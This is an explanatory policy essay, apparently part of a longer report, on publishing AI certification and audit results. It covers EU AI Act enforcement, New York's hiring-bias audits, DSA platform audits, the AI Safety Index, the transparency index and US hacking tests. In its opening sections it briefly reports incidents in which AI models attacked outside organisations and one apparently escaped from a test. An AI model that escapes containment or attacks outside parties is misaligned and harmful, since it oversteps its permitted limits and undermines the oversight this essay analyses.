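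The AI Office could not penalise anyone under these rules until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, examine models, order a developer to reduce a risk and have a model withdrawn from the market. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

The European Commission prefers to start with technical discussions and use its formal powers if those fail. Its AI Office soon turned to those powers, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, had found the office very cooperative before then.

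The EU AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' attacks on outside organisations after judging that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Unlike a regulator, an ordinary reader who finds a voluntary disclosure inadequate cannot demand a better one. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open as early as December.

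The AI Act may not apply to these attacks. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. Yicai reported in August that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI attack from "a company blog post". A legal duty to report is of limited use if developers and regulators disagree about when it applies.

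The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes tools that let the public complain about AI systems and employees report violations. The AI Office treats these complaints and reports as confidential. A certification body would not learn from these tools that customers had complained about a system it had certified.

### New York's hiring audits

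New York City's Local Law 144 is one of the closest precedents for requiring AI audits to be published. Since July 2023, employers in the city that use certain automated tools to select candidates have had to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year. They must also post a summary of the results on their websites.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and ethnic group. If the software recommends 50 of every 100 men and 40 of every 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 40 ÷ 50, or 0.8. American employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Job applicants can therefore compare employers on a single number, which they cannot do with most AI certificates.

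In practice, few people could find audit results to compare. For *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, 155 students looked for the required documents from 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, which applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. Each employer decides whether its own tool does. An employer without a posted audit might use no such tool, might have decided that a manager makes the real decision, or might be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider can infer nothing from the absence of an audit. The uncertainty that stops unravelling among voluntary certificates can therefore persist even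 when a law makes publication compulsory.

The good published ratios may also be misleading. If employers with poor results are more likely to decide that the law doesn't cover them, the public will see mostly favourable audits even if every auditor is honest. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has met its duty under this law, which doesn't require it to fix the tool, but it could then face a discrimination claim under other laws. An employer with a biased tool may therefore be safer publishing nothing and risking a $500 fine for a first violation.

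The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and found it ineffective. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had examined 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. That is unsurprising, because applicants who don't know that software rejected them have no reason to complain. When the auditors called the city's helpline about hiring tools, staff misdirected three quarters of the calls.

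A law requiring AI companies to publish certification results could avoid some of these problems by having a public authority list the products the law covers, so that people could see which results were missing. The authority would also need to check companies itself, as the Comptroller did, since users can rarely tell that something is wrong.

### Platform audits under the Digital Services Act

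The EU requires much more of the largest online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission publishes a list of them, which makes it fairly clear who must comply. Each platform pays for a yearly independent audit of duties such as explaining how it recommends content and reducing risks to children. The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments or negative. Unless it is positive without comments, the platform must explain within a month how it will act on the auditor's recommendations, or why it won't.

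The platform must publish the auditor's report and its own response within three months of receiving the report. It must therefore publish even a negative opinion, whereas most AI certification schemes don't require a refusal to certify to be published. The platform may remove confidential or dangerous details from the public version, but it must send the Commission and the national regulator the complete report and the reasons for each removal. Under SB 813, by contrast, California may receive only a redacted version of an auditor's annual report.

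The platforms published their first audits in late 2024, most of them carried out by large accounting firms. The reports run to hundreds of pages and give auditors' conclusions on individual duties, so the public learns far more from them than from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. But the DSA leaves terms such as "systemic risk" rather open, and the auditors often used definitions and benchmarks supplied by the platforms, so two platforms that received the same audit opinion may not have met the same standard. In several reports, auditors also gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, which were among those readers most wanted to know about.

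Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt warned in 2021, while the law was still a proposal, that auditors who depend on a few very large clients could come under their influence. The final law limits this risk, although the platform still chooses the firm that audits it. The fee can't depend on the result, the same firm can't audit a platform for more than ten years in a row, and it can't sell related services to the platform shortly before or after an audit.

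An audit opinion does not bind the Commission, which can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. It issued its first DSA fine, of €120 million, to the social network X in December 2025. One violation involved the blue "verified" checkmarks, which X gave to anyone who paid, without meaningfully checking who was behind the account. The Commission found that this deceived users. An AI certificate issued without a proper test would mislead people in much the same way.

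### Grades that companies did not request

The Future of Life Institute published the fourth edition of its index in July 2026. The institute collected evidence on nine companies, and seven outside experts graded them in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and current harms.

| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 |
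| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 |

No voluntary certification scheme would publish this table, because the companies in the bottom half would not apply or would keep their results private. The index also covers company-wide conduct that a certificate for one product leaves out, such as how a company treats whistleblowers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) highlighted the finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development. An auditor who only checked whether a company followed its current framework would not object to this, because the company could fully comply with the weaker version.

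The institute says its main limitation is that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are true. A low grade may also mean that a company is secretive rather than careless. Five of the nine companies answered a survey that could have filled some of the gaps, but xAI, which had answered before, did not.

The AI Safety Index grades are generally a poor measure of how safe a particular chatbot is. Some of the evidence comes from tests of the models, but eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores do not certify how individual models perform in use. For example, a pharmacy customer would learn very little from Anthropic's C+ about a chatbot that the pharmacy chain had built on Claude.

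Small changes in grade mean even less. OpenAI scored 2.31 in the previous edition, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), and received a C+. Its score then fell by 0.03, which lowered its grade to a C. Between the editions, two experts left the panel, one joined, and the institute added two indicators. Experts also decide how much weight to give each indicator. Any of these factors could explain the 0.03 drop, but readers can't check whether they did because the experts' individual grades are confidential.

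The institute's own views also affect which indicators it uses. One of the 37 is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe, and another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. A company could reasonably disagree with the statement and still test its products carefully. These are only two indicators, but certification bodies should avoid mixing policy positions with safety requirements.

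Grades may influence companies. In December 2025, the institute advised Meta to complete the survey and share more information. By the next edition, Meta had answered the survey, published a more detailed framework and risen from sixth place to fourth. Meta was also under pressure from new laws to make such changes, so the index may not have caused them. xAI fell from fourth to seventh over the same period, which suggests that a bad grade does not influence every company.

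#### Scoring disclosure itself

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has a narrower scope and measures how much developers reveal about their models, from training data to social effects. Of the 13 companies it covers, seven submitted reports about themselves and the researchers wrote the other six, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). Companies that did not submit a report were therefore still scored.

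xAI and Midjourney scored 14 out of 100, among the lowest results in the index's history. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading developers, came out in the middle. The researchers suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. If they are right, an index can prevent the worst secrecy without producing much openness at the top. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it.

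A transparency index could count whether a company publishes its audit reports, refusals and unresolved faults, which would give the company a reason to release more than the certificate. A high score would not show that a model is safe, since a developer could disclose every detail of a dangerous one.

### US government tests

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government tests of whether advanced AI models can carry out cyberattacks. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the White House completed the framework for these tests by early August. If a model exceeds a classified threshold for hacking ability, the government asks for access to it for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to selected "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.

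The director of the National Security Agency both sets the threshold and decides which models reach it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves nobody with the relevant expertise to catch mistakes. The order also contains no public criteria for choosing trusted partners. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on AI developers for money, assess the tests. It also proposes that the government publish its criteria for partners. The agencies would still make the final decisions.

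The case for secrecy is stronger in AI safety certification than in most other certification. A list of the attacks a model can perform would help criminals choose a model, and the test questions might also teach them something. Publishing the model's name, the date of the test and whether the developer took part would reveal much less. Without those facts, the public can't tell which models the government has examined.

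The government has also acted on AI risks without showing its evidence. In June, the Commerce Department cited national security when it ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5, days after the model's release. The Future of Life Institute reports that similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model. Customers learned that officials considered a model too risky for the moment, but had little basis for judging whether the officials were right.

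Even if published, the test results would show only how capable a model is of hacking. They can show that it needs strong guardrails, but not whether it has them. AISI's published findings on Mythos 5 show that a government tester can make some of its findings public.

### Where certification fits

Certification is most useful for products that the rules for leading developers do not cover. SB 53 and the EU code apply to whoever trained the model. A pharmacy chain that adds its own instructions and filter to someone else's model, as Dosewell's owner might, would not have to publish anything under either. Bad dosing advice would also rarely count as a catastrophic risk, because it harms people one at a time. A certification body can test the chatbot that customers use and ask for internal records that researchers compiling an index never see.

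Publishing certification results is less useful for learning about companies that never apply, accidents, or a developer's conduct as a whole. Grades from outsiders cover companies that never apply and developers' overall conduct. Disclosing accidents requires a reporting law, preferably one that lets the public see a short account of each case once that is safe.

The arrangements would work better if information passed between them. If a certification body reran some of the tests in a system card, the developer could name the body and the tests in its SB 53 report. Readers of these reports may now learn that outside evaluators took part, but not which figures they confirmed. A company could also agree to send its certification body a copy of any incident report it gives a regulator. The body could then test Dosewell against a new way around its model's safeguards, even an unpublished one.

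Regulators could check the certification bodies. The AI Office can commission independent evaluations of models, so it could run back-checks like those in Gujarat. Lawmakers who want published audits could use the DSA as a model, since it names the companies covered, makes negative audit opinions public and gives regulators the unredacted report.

Sharing evidence between these methods can also make a developer's unchecked claim look independently confirmed. Suppose a developer writes in its system card that its filter stops 99% of dangerous requests. An index gives the developer credit for the claim, a certification body accepts it as documentary evidence, and a state report repeats it. A customer who finds the figure in all four places might think that four organisations had confirmed it, when the other three had relied on the developer. Anyone who repeats a safety figure should state who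 measured it and whether they checked it themselves.
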